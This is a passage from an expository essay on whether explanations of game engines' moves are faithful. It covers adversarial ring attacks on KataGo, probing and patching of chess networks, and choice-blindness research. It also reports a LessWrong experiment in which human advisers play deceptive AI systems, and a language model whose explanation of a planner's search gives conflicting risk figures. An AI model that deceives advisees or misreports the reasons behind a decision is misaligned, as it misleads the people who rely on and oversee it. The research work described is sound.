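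KataGo's developer, David Wu, posting on a Go forum as lightvector, suggested a rule the network might be following instead. The rule, which he called an oversimplification, is to start anywhere on the group, walk along it in every direction and count liberties or eyes until the group ends. A ring has no end, so this count could go round and include the same liberties again. In a discussion titled *Go has been un-solved*, someone objected that KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo copes with such groups until a large ring is present and then consistently fails. The comparison is good evidence that the ring matters, but weaker evidence for Wu's particular rule, since other faulty rules could also fail on rings.

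From December 2022, Wu started a small fraction of KataGo's training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new version using only 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. These wins count against the explanation that KataGo had learned to protect rings, which a commentator could reasonably have given after seeing the first 50 games.

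Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new attackers beat all of them.

| Defence | Result against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Lost 56% of games |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | Lost 42% of games |
| A transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network | Lost 78% of games |

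The defended engines used 65,536 visits per move in all these games. The successful attacks varied the size of the ring and the stones inside it, in ways that make little difference to a person. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the engines still fail to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn. The engines seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what the rings have in common.

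One attack that did not depend on rings led a KataGo network from late 2023 to give away two stones for no benefit, which brought a dead enemy group back to life. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched longer.

The win rates don't show how often ordinary commentary on KataGo is wrong, because the attackers had trained specifically to produce these positions, and large rings are rare in normal games. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. On an ordinary group, KataGo's method and a player's usually lead to the same conclusion, so people could watch it play for years without noticing that the methods differed.

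## What is represented inside game-playing networks

Stockfish and Leela, like KataGo, evaluate positions using neural networks, whose millions of learned numbers have no labels. But researchers can record a network's internal activity as it processes a position, then test whether a concept such as king safety is represented there and whether it affects the output. They can check an annotator's explanation against the results.

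A network works in stages called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, and passes them on.

### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in a network that had learned chess only by playing against itself. Their list included the components of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as mobility and king safety, and 116 concepts they programmed themselves, such as whether a position contains a fork. For each concept, they trained probes on every layer at many points in AlphaZero's training. A probe is a simple model that tries to predict the concept from the activations:

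prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Each z is one of the layer's 16,384 activations, each w is a weight, and b is a constant. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. The penalty kept the probes too simple to compute a complicated concept on their own. They then tested each probe on new positions and scored it on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing.

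Many concepts became readable at about the same time, starting around 32,000 steps into a million-step training run. From 64,000 steps, a probe on the tenth layer could predict Stockfish 8's total score with a result above 0.75. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and were more accurate at deeper layers. The network therefore seems to compute some of the opponent's possible moves without search.

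Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games from different stages of training before he saw these results. He thought the 16,000-step version evaluated material crudely and the 64,000-step version evaluated king safety better than the 32,000-step one. His judgments fit a separate analysis in which material began to predict AlphaZero's evaluations at 16,000 steps, while king safety and mobility did so only from 32,000.

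Some concepts fitted badly, especially those about pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty was partly responsible, because the board usually has many pawns and a probe limited to a few activations can't track them all. Stockfish's overall score for threats was also hard to predict, although more specific threats, such as a possible capture of the queen, were easy. The overall score depends on how heavily Stockfish weights each threat, and AlphaZero may detect the same threats but weight them differently. A poor fit is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

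In 12 of the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score, the probe's prediction was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search plays out captures before applying the evaluation function, so the function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be taken. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network must account for this.

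### Readable but unused

Imagine a tiny network that scores each move using three activations, for material, mobility and whether a rook stands on an open file. Its output is

score = material + 0.1 × mobility + 0 × open file

A probe could detect the open file perfectly from the third activation, but the network would choose the same move if that activation were always zero, so "It moved the rook because the file was open" would be a false process claim. Even with the third activation deleted, a probe could often predict the open file from mobility alone, because rooks on open files have more moves. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a concept from something merely correlated with it.

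*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes on real language networks also detect a grammatical property, such as tense, about equally well whether or not the network's task required it.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes with behavioural tests to study an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. For each useful pattern, they built positions in which the program would lose unless it used the pattern correctly. By the end of training, it could use all of them. But in a quarter of the tests for wasted moves, it still filled cells that could not affect the result. Even when a probe detects a pattern accurately and the program passes the matching test, it may have passed for some other reason. Checking this requires changing the activations and seeing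 whether the move changes.

### Disturbing the squares of future moves

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this with Leela's policy network, running it without search. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads move information between them.

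In one puzzle, White wins only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network could choose the knight move because it looks like a typical sacrifice, or because the network has in some sense calculated the checkmate. In the second case, the activations on h4 should affect its choice even though no piece moves there until White's second move.

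Their method, activation patching, goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the knight move.
2. Make a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that makes the knight move much less attractive to the network. Run the network on this board and save the activations.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but on one square in one layer, substitute the saved activations.
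4. Measure how far the probability of the knight move falls.

They chose changes that strongly affected Leela but only slightly affected a weaker network, so that a simple rule of thumb would probably miss the difference. They also kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network did not, about 22,500 out of 900,000.

In layer 10, patching the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares averaged 0.55, which would turn 50% into about 37%. Those 61 squares exclude the altered square and the target of the first move.

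They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights. When they zeroed only the weight linking these two squares in this head, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

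The explanation "It gave up the knight so that the rook could mate on h4" therefore describes how this network chose its move much better than a sceptic might expect. But the evidence comes from difficult tactical puzzles that the network solved. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and most strategic explanations are about quieter positions.

They also left open whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles that each had two about equally good first moves. Patching a later square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, so the network seems to compare the two lines. Cruz also found effects from the player's third and fourth moves, though the fourth seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

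The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. It also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. A finding about one kind of sacrifice may therefore not apply to another. Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect. The network may use this information in a way that patching misses, or it may not use it.

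### Solutions that disappear

Leela's network sometimes favors the right move in an earlier layer and then outputs a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) cancelled the contributions of all the layers after a given point and sent the activations straight to the network's output stage, which gave a move preference for every layer. In a tournament between these preferences, the first layer's was rated 609, the second-to-last layer's 1670 and the full network's 2268.

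Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, which an intermediate layer solved but the full network did not. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move. When the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles, the squares of the winning line's later moves still had an unusually large effect. In many of these puzzles, the network had represented the winning line but chose another move, so the natural explanation that it missed the sacrifice would often be wrong.

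They think a learned preference for safe play in the late layers overrides the solution. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but it may not be the whole cause. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same shift also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, where there was no solution to override. Most of the forgotten puzzles have a check or a capture as their answer, so a general push towards aggressive moves would help regardless of why the network had failed.

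In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed a single decision through a newer Leela network. They broke its activations into many small components, called features, and checked some of them against the rules of chess. For example, one feature is active on squares that an enemy rook guards along a rank.

In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. A knight on g7 stops Black's rook on f7 from guarding the pawn. The network gave the checkmate a probability of only 28.8%. When the researchers copied the rook feature from g7 to h7, as if the rook did guard the pawn, the probability fell to 9.3%. So the probability the network gave the checkmate depended partly on the rook not guarding h7.

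They then removed White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. In a separate run, they left the pawn on the board but switched off the feature that detects it.

| Move | Original position | Pawn on g2 removed | Feature for the pawn switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

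Few annotators would mention the g2 pawn, but it had a larger effect than the rook. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network puts too much weight on defence. That is plausible and similar to what Sandmann and colleagues found, but it rests on one position. The experiments in the last two columns are also nearly the same, because a network that can't detect a pawn is much like one given a board without it.

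### Do late layers become alien?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, argue that networks move away from human concepts as they get better at chess. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They took positions illustrating six concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, from a standard test suite, and added 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places, making memorised openings useless.

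Their probes on layers 2 and 5 identified the concepts with up to about 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, and guessing would score 50% if half the positions contained the concept. They describe the late layers as "alien" and see a conflict between playing well and thinking in human terms.

The fall in accuracy is probably real, but it has more ordinary explanations. The network's input is a string of symbols describing the position, followed by a symbol for a candidate move. Two of the three probes used only the activations for that final move symbol. In the late layers, those activations are mainly needed to estimate how good the move is. Information about a knight outpost could remain in the activations for other symbols, or the network could have used it and then dropped it.

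The third probe read all the symbols, but it did worse than the other two even on standard positions, where it scored 57% to 67% and a simple probe on the move symbol scored 71% to 82%. It probably scored lower because it was hard to train on so few positions. Missing information can't be the reason, since the third probe could have matched the simple one by giving every other symbol a weight of zero.

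Concepts also fade in other networks, for reasons unrelated to alien thinking. In AlphaZero, probes for threats and material did best on early layers and much worse on late ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these concepts as intermediate steps and then discards them, or encodes them in a form that a simple probe can't read. In the Hex program, the middle layers were best for long-term patterns and the last layers for patterns that could win immediately. Lin and colleagues found that, in Leela's late layers, the features that affect a move are concentrated on its starting and target squares, so one would expect a concept that describes the whole board to fade there.

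Some late layers also do things players have names for. Maia-3 is a chess network trained to imitate human players, with an adjustable rating. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off its attention heads one at a time and measured how much each affected a given move. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 increased the average depth of the heads that mattered for knight forks by 0.88 of a layer, in a network with only eight. One of the later heads links squares that are a knight's move apart. *Chessformer* (2026) also describes features in Maia-3 that correspond to forks and pins. But Maia-3 learned from human games, so it is weaker evidence about networks that learned by themselves.

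To find out what happens as a network improves, it is better to compare weaker and stronger versions of it than to compare its early and late layers, which are stages of one calculation. McGrath and colleagues compared versions of AlphaZero and found that many human concepts became easier to read from the network as it got stronger.

Lomasov and colleagues' second argument is that accuracy falls by 10% to 20% on Chess960 when the probes are trained only on standard chess. In their table, the fall ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages 7.6. This may show, as they believe, that the network relies on familiar patterns. But some of the fall may come from the probes, which were not trained on Chess960 either.

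Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined, so AlphaZero could contain others that no player has named. Another team extracted some of these and taught them to grandmasters. A researcher could test whether late layers still depend on human concepts by disturbing the activations that encode a knight outpost in an early layer. If the network's move changed in positions where the outpost mattered, the concept would still be affecting its play, whether or not a probe could find it in layer 15.

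### From the network to the move

All the patching experiments above used networks without search, but search can override a network's top move, just as it corrected the handwritten evaluation in Sadler's account of Stockfish. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the correct move. The engine would therefore have played a different move from the network's top move in nearly all of these puzzles.

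The search can also use a concept before the network represents it. In the Hex program, the search could use patterns earlier in training than probes could detect them in the network, which learned them later by imitating the search's choices. So early in training, a probe could have missed a concept that was deciding the program's moves.

Sandmann and colleagues also ran the full engine with move preferences from the network's second-to-last layer instead of the final ones. The engine needed less search to solve the forgotten puzzles, but it did worse on puzzles that the network already got right.

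A similar experiment could test a particular story, such as "Leela moved its bishop to stop the e-pawn." A researcher would find the activations that represent the pawn's advance, then suppress them in every position the search evaluates, since the advance may matter only several moves later. As a control, the researcher would suppress an unrelated feature by the same amount. If Leela changed its move only when the pawn-advance activations were suppressed, the story would be a well-supported process claim about the engine. If the network's probabilities changed but Leela still played the bishop move, the concept would affect the network, but the search would reach the same move without it.

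## Experiments with players who are given explanations

Someone reading an annotation usually can't run any of these tests and has to judge it by the words and the board. Unfaithful explanations would do little harm if readers could recognise the faithful ones, and might do little harm if people learned just as much chess from them. The evidence on both points is indirect, because no study described here compares an explanation known to be faithful with an equally fluent false one.

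### Rationales built from Stockfish's evaluation

In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) asked whether explaining an engine's moves could make people better at chess. They used Stockfish, which then still had a handwritten evaluation with more than 100 terms. Their program picked the terms that counted most for the recommended move and put them into ready-made sentences. Because the terms had different scales, they first standardised each one using its average and spread over 120 random positions. If a player proposed a move from the bottom third of the legal moves, the program gave a reason against it.

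The evaluation had no term for checkmate, so in a second version Das and Chernova added three facts that a chess expert would mention: whether the move leads to a capture, a check or a checkmate. They gave these facts more weight than any of the engine's own terms.

Das and Chernova recruited 68 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. All had passed a short test on the rules. The researchers excluded eight who had missed a day or won every game, which left 60 in four randomly assigned groups.

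| Group | Help during practice games |
|---|---|
| No help | None |
| Hints | The best move, highlighted |
| Engine terms | The highlighted move and a sentence based on the evaluation |
| Engine terms and chess facts | The same, plus the added facts where they applied |

On each of three consecutive days, everyone played three test games without help, three practice games with the kind of help assigned to their group, and three more test games. They always played White against Stockfish, in endings that White could win in fewer than five moves, and had ten moves to do it. Since nobody had help in the test games, differences between the groups' test results should reflect what the players had learned.

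Das and Chernova measured how often players won, counting draws and unfinished games as half a win, and how their moves ranked among the legal moves. Players who received only the engine's terms did not do significantly better on either measure than players with no help or with bare hints. Players who also received the chess facts won significantly more often than players with no help or with bare hints. Their moves ranked significantly higher than those of players with no help, but not significantly higher than those of players with bare hints.

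The two groups that received sentences did not differ significantly on either measure. So although only the group given the added facts beat the baselines, the experiment doesn't establish that those facts were the reason. With about 15 players in each group, it could easily have missed a real difference. Das and Chernova suspect that a longer study would have found one.

None of the three added facts was in the evaluation, but the one about mate probably made the explanations more faithful to the engine as a whole. Stockfish also searches, and when it finds a forced mate, "This leads to mate" is close to the full reason for the move, while mobility did not decide it. This is less clear for the other two facts, because a move can give check and be best for some other reason. The results therefore do not necessarily show that a rationale becomes more useful when it departs from the engine's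 own reasons.

An experimenter could separate usefulness from faithfulness by giving one group true facts about the position that had no effect on the engine's choice. If those players improved as much as players who received the real reasons, faithfulness would not explain the improvement. Another group could receive sentences about randomly chosen terms, in case any text makes people look at the board longer.

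The players were also near-beginners practising short wins, so they may mainly have learned to look for checks, captures and mates, much as Watson recommends. That is good advice regardless of what the engine computed. The experiment is very weak evidence about whether a sentence of explanation would help a club player understand a quiet rook move.

From the second day, players who received the chess facts rated their improvement significantly higher than those who received only the engine's terms, although the two groups' test performance did not differ significantly. An explanation may give people a stronger sense of progress without teaching them more.

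### What people like in a rationale

Ehsan and colleagues tested their Frogger rationales on people who watched the game without playing it. They collected the spoken reasons from 60 people who played a version that paused for ten seconds after each action, which yielded over 2,000 examples. The players could correct the automatic transcripts.

They trained two generators. One received only the seven-by-seven squares around the frog and tended to produce short remarks about the next step. The other received the whole board and produced longer remarks that looked further ahead. For the same move to the right, the first mentioned cars to the left and in front, while the second gave the reason that a central position would leave more time to react.

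In the first study, 128 people watched five videos of the frog taking an action. Each video came with a generated rationale, a random one from the collection, and one that three researchers had chosen as the best human explanation. The viewers rated how much each rationale gave them confidence in the frog, sounded human, justified the action and helped them understand it. Generated rationales scored well above random ones but below the best human ones.

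In their comments, the viewers said they liked rationales that described the scene accurately, read well, and showed awareness of danger and forward planning. They also liked rationales that resembled their own thinking, and some judged whether a rationale was understandable by asking whether they would have given the same reasons. None of these qualities makes a rationale faithful, and a preference for familiar reasoning could count against a faithful explanation of a machine that works differently from a person, such as KataGo.

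The actions in these videos came from human players, not a program, and Ehsan and colleagues had the generators supply reasons afterwards. Viewers rated how well a rationale helped them understand "why the agent behaved as it did", but there was no machine decision for the rationale to describe.

Another 65 people compared the two generators. They preferred the whole-board rationales by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, by 46 to 17 for a companion robot that had made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for one that had done something unexpected. Many wanted the extra detail so they could follow the robot's reasoning and correct it. But Ehsan and colleagues had found that a program could learn to play Frogger well from the small window alone. If such a program were paired with the whole-board generator, a rationale might mention a truck outside that window, which would mislead someone using the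 rationale to trace a mistake.

Experts may be harder to satisfy. The titled players preferred Press and Golubev's higher-scoring motifs, but that is not evidence that they can recognise a faithful explanation.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts by example

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess players concepts from AlphaZero without putting them into words. They looked for concepts that people might not have, so they couldn't start from a list of human concepts the way the earlier study with probes did.

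They used AlphaZero's search instead. From a given position, they took the line that the search preferred and another that it rated clearly worse. They then looked for a list of weights, v, such that

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the network's activations after a certain number of moves in the preferred line, and z⁻ for its activations after the same number of moves in the worse line. As in a probe, v·z is a weighted sum of the activations, and most of the weights end up at zero. If the same v also separates good lines from bad in other positions, it may represent an idea that those positions share. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way.

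Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues trained an early version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and tested it on others. They kept only concepts that the early version lacked and could learn this way, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Early versions trained on positions that illustrated the remaining concepts improved more than versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues then discarded 27.1% of the remaining concepts because activations from human games could represent them too well for them to count as new.

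Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final experiment. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

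| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give its standard error as 0.12, but the ordinary formula gives at least 0.3 for 13 results spread out like these. The gain is still more than twice that, so it is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

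A more serious problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group, whereas the early versions of AlphaZero were compared with versions trained on random positions. The grandmasters may have just learned to expect strange moves, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for part of the improvement. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), their earlier account of the work, reports that grandmasters sometimes named AlphaZero's move but did not choose it. Some of the gain could therefore come from being more willing to play a move they had already considered. Giving other grandmasters random AlphaZero positions to study would help to settle this.

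One puzzle illustrates the uses and limits of verbal explanation. A grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. Later in the line, White sacrificed the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works only because the pawn's move to h6 weakened Black's king. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

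This is a clear merit claim about one position, but the concept is whatever this puzzle shares with the others in its set. Schut and colleagues describe it loosely as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends and often improving piece placement, and they concede that the common element may not be clear. The grandmaster who studied that set nevertheless went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

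If players can learn from moves alone, their progress after reading an annotated game is weak evidence that the annotations are faithful. Bare hints did not significantly help Das and Chernova's players, but those players saw one highlighted move at a time and had little experience to relate it to. The grandmasters saw whole continuations and could compare them with thousands of familiar positions. They were given no explanations, but they probably put the ideas into words for themselves. One wrote that a queen move stopped a black knight from reaching e4 and protected f4.

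### Honest and dishonest advisers

A small experiment on the forum LessWrong tested more directly whether a player can tell good explanations from bad. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which a weaker player, Alex, received advice from three stronger ones. Zane was honest, while the other two, Adam and a poster called aphyer, secretly wanted Alex to lose. The game was meant to imitate a person taking advice from AI systems that know more and may be lying.

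Alex played White against Komodo 12, set to a level that Zane estimated at about 1200 to 1300 on the American rating scale. Alex's level was very roughly 800 to 900, and the strongest adviser's was about 1500 to 1600. All four discussed the moves online for two and a half hours. Alex won, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that aphyer was the honest adviser.

On move 21, Zane recommended putting the queen on d5. Aphyer also thought this was best but argued against it, warning insincerely that the queen might get trapped there and hinting that Zane was plotting. Alex chose a more cautious queen move. A later engine check showed that the queen could have been trapped on d5, so aphyer's lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake.

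Near the end, Zane suggested a good pawn push that gave up material for a simpler, winning ending. The others found it suspicious, and Alex played something else. An honest recommendation can thus be less plausible than a dishonest one. Alex had mostly tried to judge the moves and paid less attention to which adviser was lying, and this approach turned out well. But the liars had given good advice for the first half of the game to win trust, and Komodo's position collapsed before aphyer could exploit that trust.

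The second game went worse for the player, who was new to chess and had three advisers rated around 1900, two of them liars. One liar suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but the beginner was short of time, took the rook and lost the queen. The beginner could not follow lines of more than a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general strategy, which made it harder for the honest one to show who was right. Strategic arguments may be especially hard for weak players to check, though this player was also confused by chess notation and did not know that there were two liars.

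Zane never organised a third game. Two games with different players, advisers and opponents can't show how often deception succeeds, but a controlled experiment outside chess is consistent with their results. Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) found in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* that an adviser who gave false information when ignored gained more influence than an honest one. Individuals, pairs who could talk to each other, and majorities in groups all followed the strategic adviser.

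### Explaining one's own choices

Most annotators are not trying to mislead anyone, so research on sincere mistakes is more relevant to them. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed such mistakes in 1977, asking how accurately people explain their own behaviour. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* takes up the same question. In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known example, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, as an observer would. An annotator explaining an engine's move also has to work out a plausible cause as an observer.

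In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues, participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but in three trials used a card trick to hand over the other one. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and that 70% remained undetected after the experiment.

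Some participants justified their choice with features that only the swapped photograph had, so these could not have been their original reasons. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the reasons people gave for swapped photographs and for real choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity, so a listener would have had little chance of telling them apart. Psychologists call the effect choice blindness, and *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with consumer choices, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

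The main criticism is that people may notice a swap and not mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computer version with colour photographs and eight swaps in 30 trials. The 41 participants reported 56.4% of the swaps immediately. The researchers then told them about the manipulation and asked which trials it had affected, which raised the total reported to 92.1%. Ten participants had reported no swaps during the experiment but later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight. Nine of the ten had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had simply given reasons for the picture on the screen.

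With black-and-white faces, 23 other participants reported 59.8% of the swaps immediately and 71.7% either immediately or afterwards. They also made more mistakes when identifying the swaps afterwards. In both experiments, participants' pupils widened more after swapped pictures than after unswapped ones, even when they had not reported a swap at the time.

Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people detect swaps without reporting them. The evidence is strong for their own experiments, especially the one with colour photographs, but weaker for the original study, in which an experimenter handed over a physical card and participants had less reason to suspect a swap. Some participants may also have noticed nothing at the time and identified swaps afterwards by recalling which pictures they disliked. The pupil measurements make this less likely, but pupils can also widen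 from surprise that the person never consciously connects with a swap.

Someone who notices the swap and plays along is not confabulating, because the explanation is not sincere. Similarly, an annotator who has no idea why the engine chose a move may still supply a plausible reason, because publishers and readers expect one for every important move. Readers could not tell from the text whether the annotator believed it.

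Strong players also have trouble explaining their own moves. The English grandmaster Luke McShane discussed this in his Spectator chess column after watching ChatGPT give nonsensical reasons for illegal moves. In *Bot moves*, McShane (2023) writes that he can sometimes explain a move lucidly, but finds it frustrating to reconstruct his thinking after a game. He finds "logical lacunae", or gaps in the reasoning, that he cannot explain, even when he was thinking carefully and with a purpose rather than playing on instinct.

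Asking a player after the game is therefore a less reliable check on commentary than it seems, since the player may fill such gaps with a plausible reason. McShane at least remembers enough of his thinking to notice that something is missing, but an annotator who has only an engine's moves has no memory of the thinking behind them to compare an explanation with.

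## Explanations that language models write for moves and searches in games

An annotator usually has only an engine's moves and scores, but a language model can work with much more. Developers can give it the stored record of a search and ask it to explain the decision, or connect it to a chess network and train it on explanations built from search. The model can also choose a move itself and explain its choice.

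To be faithful, an explanation of a recorded search has to match what another program did, which is fairly easy to check against the record. A model trained on explanations built from search may write as if it had compared several lines, even though it doesn't run the search that its training text described. A faithful explanation of the model's own move has to match a computation inside the model, which nobody can read directly.

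### Explaining a recorded search

Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built a system that answers questions about a planner's decisions. They tested it on FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent crosses ice to reach a goal. The ice has holes, and the agent often slides in a direction it did not choose. The system works in five steps:

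1. The planner chooses a move by Monte Carlo tree search and saves the tree, including visit counts, estimated values and possible outcomes.
2. A language model, Llama 3.3, converts the user's question into a short form that specifies the type of question and the position, action or path it concerns.
3. A set of rules checks whether the saved tree contains enough evidence for an answer.
4. If it does not, the planner runs more simulations from the position in question.
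5. The language model receives the question and the relevant statistics and writes an answer.

The extra simulations in step 4 can make an answer less faithful. Suppose a user asks why the agent didn't go up, and the original search had hardly tried that move. The faithful answer is that a few poor early results led the search to focus on other moves. More simulations might show that going up usually ends in a hole, which is a good reason to avoid the move but played no part in the original choice. An answer to "What would have happened?" can use the new simulations freely, but an answer to "Why not?" should keep them separate from the original ones.

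Lu and colleagues wrote 21 questions and paired each with a saved tree. The language model identified the right position for 20 of them but the right action for only 15. The researchers then checked whether each answer mentioned the action the agent had chosen, the action the user had asked about, and some evidence about risk. Fifteen of the 21 answers passed every check that applied.

The paper includes one complete answer, to the question of why the agent chose Left. According to the answer, the planner rejected Down and Right because of their high risk and lower average values. A list of supporting figures follows this explanation.

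| Move | Average value | Risk in the prose | Risk in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (chosen) | −0.733 | No figure | 58.4% |
| Down | −0.789 | 34.1% | 78.4% |
| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The two figures for Down cannot both be right. The language model wrote both the list and the prose, so only the saved tree could show which is correct, but 78.4% fits the argument much better. At a risk of 34.1%, Down would be the safest of the three moves, and its risk would be a reason to choose it. Lu and colleagues criticise the answer for its length and for leaving out an available move without explanation, but they don't mention the conflicting figures.

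A language model is likely to repeat the right figures if they are in its input. But it generates the answer word by word, and nothing in the system forces the words to match the record. A keyword check can't detect a mismatch, because an answer that mentions Left and discusses risk passes whatever the numbers are, even if the model swapped the risks of Left and Down.

A program could catch the wrong number by checking every figure against the saved tree, but it would still miss a false claim about why the move was chosen. Falling into a hole presumably lowers a move's average, so danger affects the choice, but the separate risk rate may be used only in the explanation. The answer also gives Left's high average as the reason for the choice. Many versions of the search play the most visited move instead, and the answer gives a visit count only for Left. Even if the risk for Down were correct,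 the stated reasons might not be the ones that decided the move.

The system in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates each question into formal logic, which keeps the evidence it takes from the search tree consistent with the rules of the task. Lu and colleagues object that experts have to revise the logic for every new task. The logic constrains only the evidence, so a language model can still make mistakes when it turns that evidence into sentences.

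Another solution is to generate explanations without a language model. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) wrote rules that pick out important statistics and insert them into ready-made sentences. For one position in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the generated explanation gave the program a 54.91% chance of winning after its chosen move. It also included the statement that the move "was not chosen based on that metric", since 95 other moves had higher estimates. The deciding factor was a second score, which averages the results of all simulations in which a move is played at any point, not only those that begin with it. The search used this score to decide which moves to explore, so the explanation is a well-supported process claim, and one that an annotator would be very unlikely to guess.

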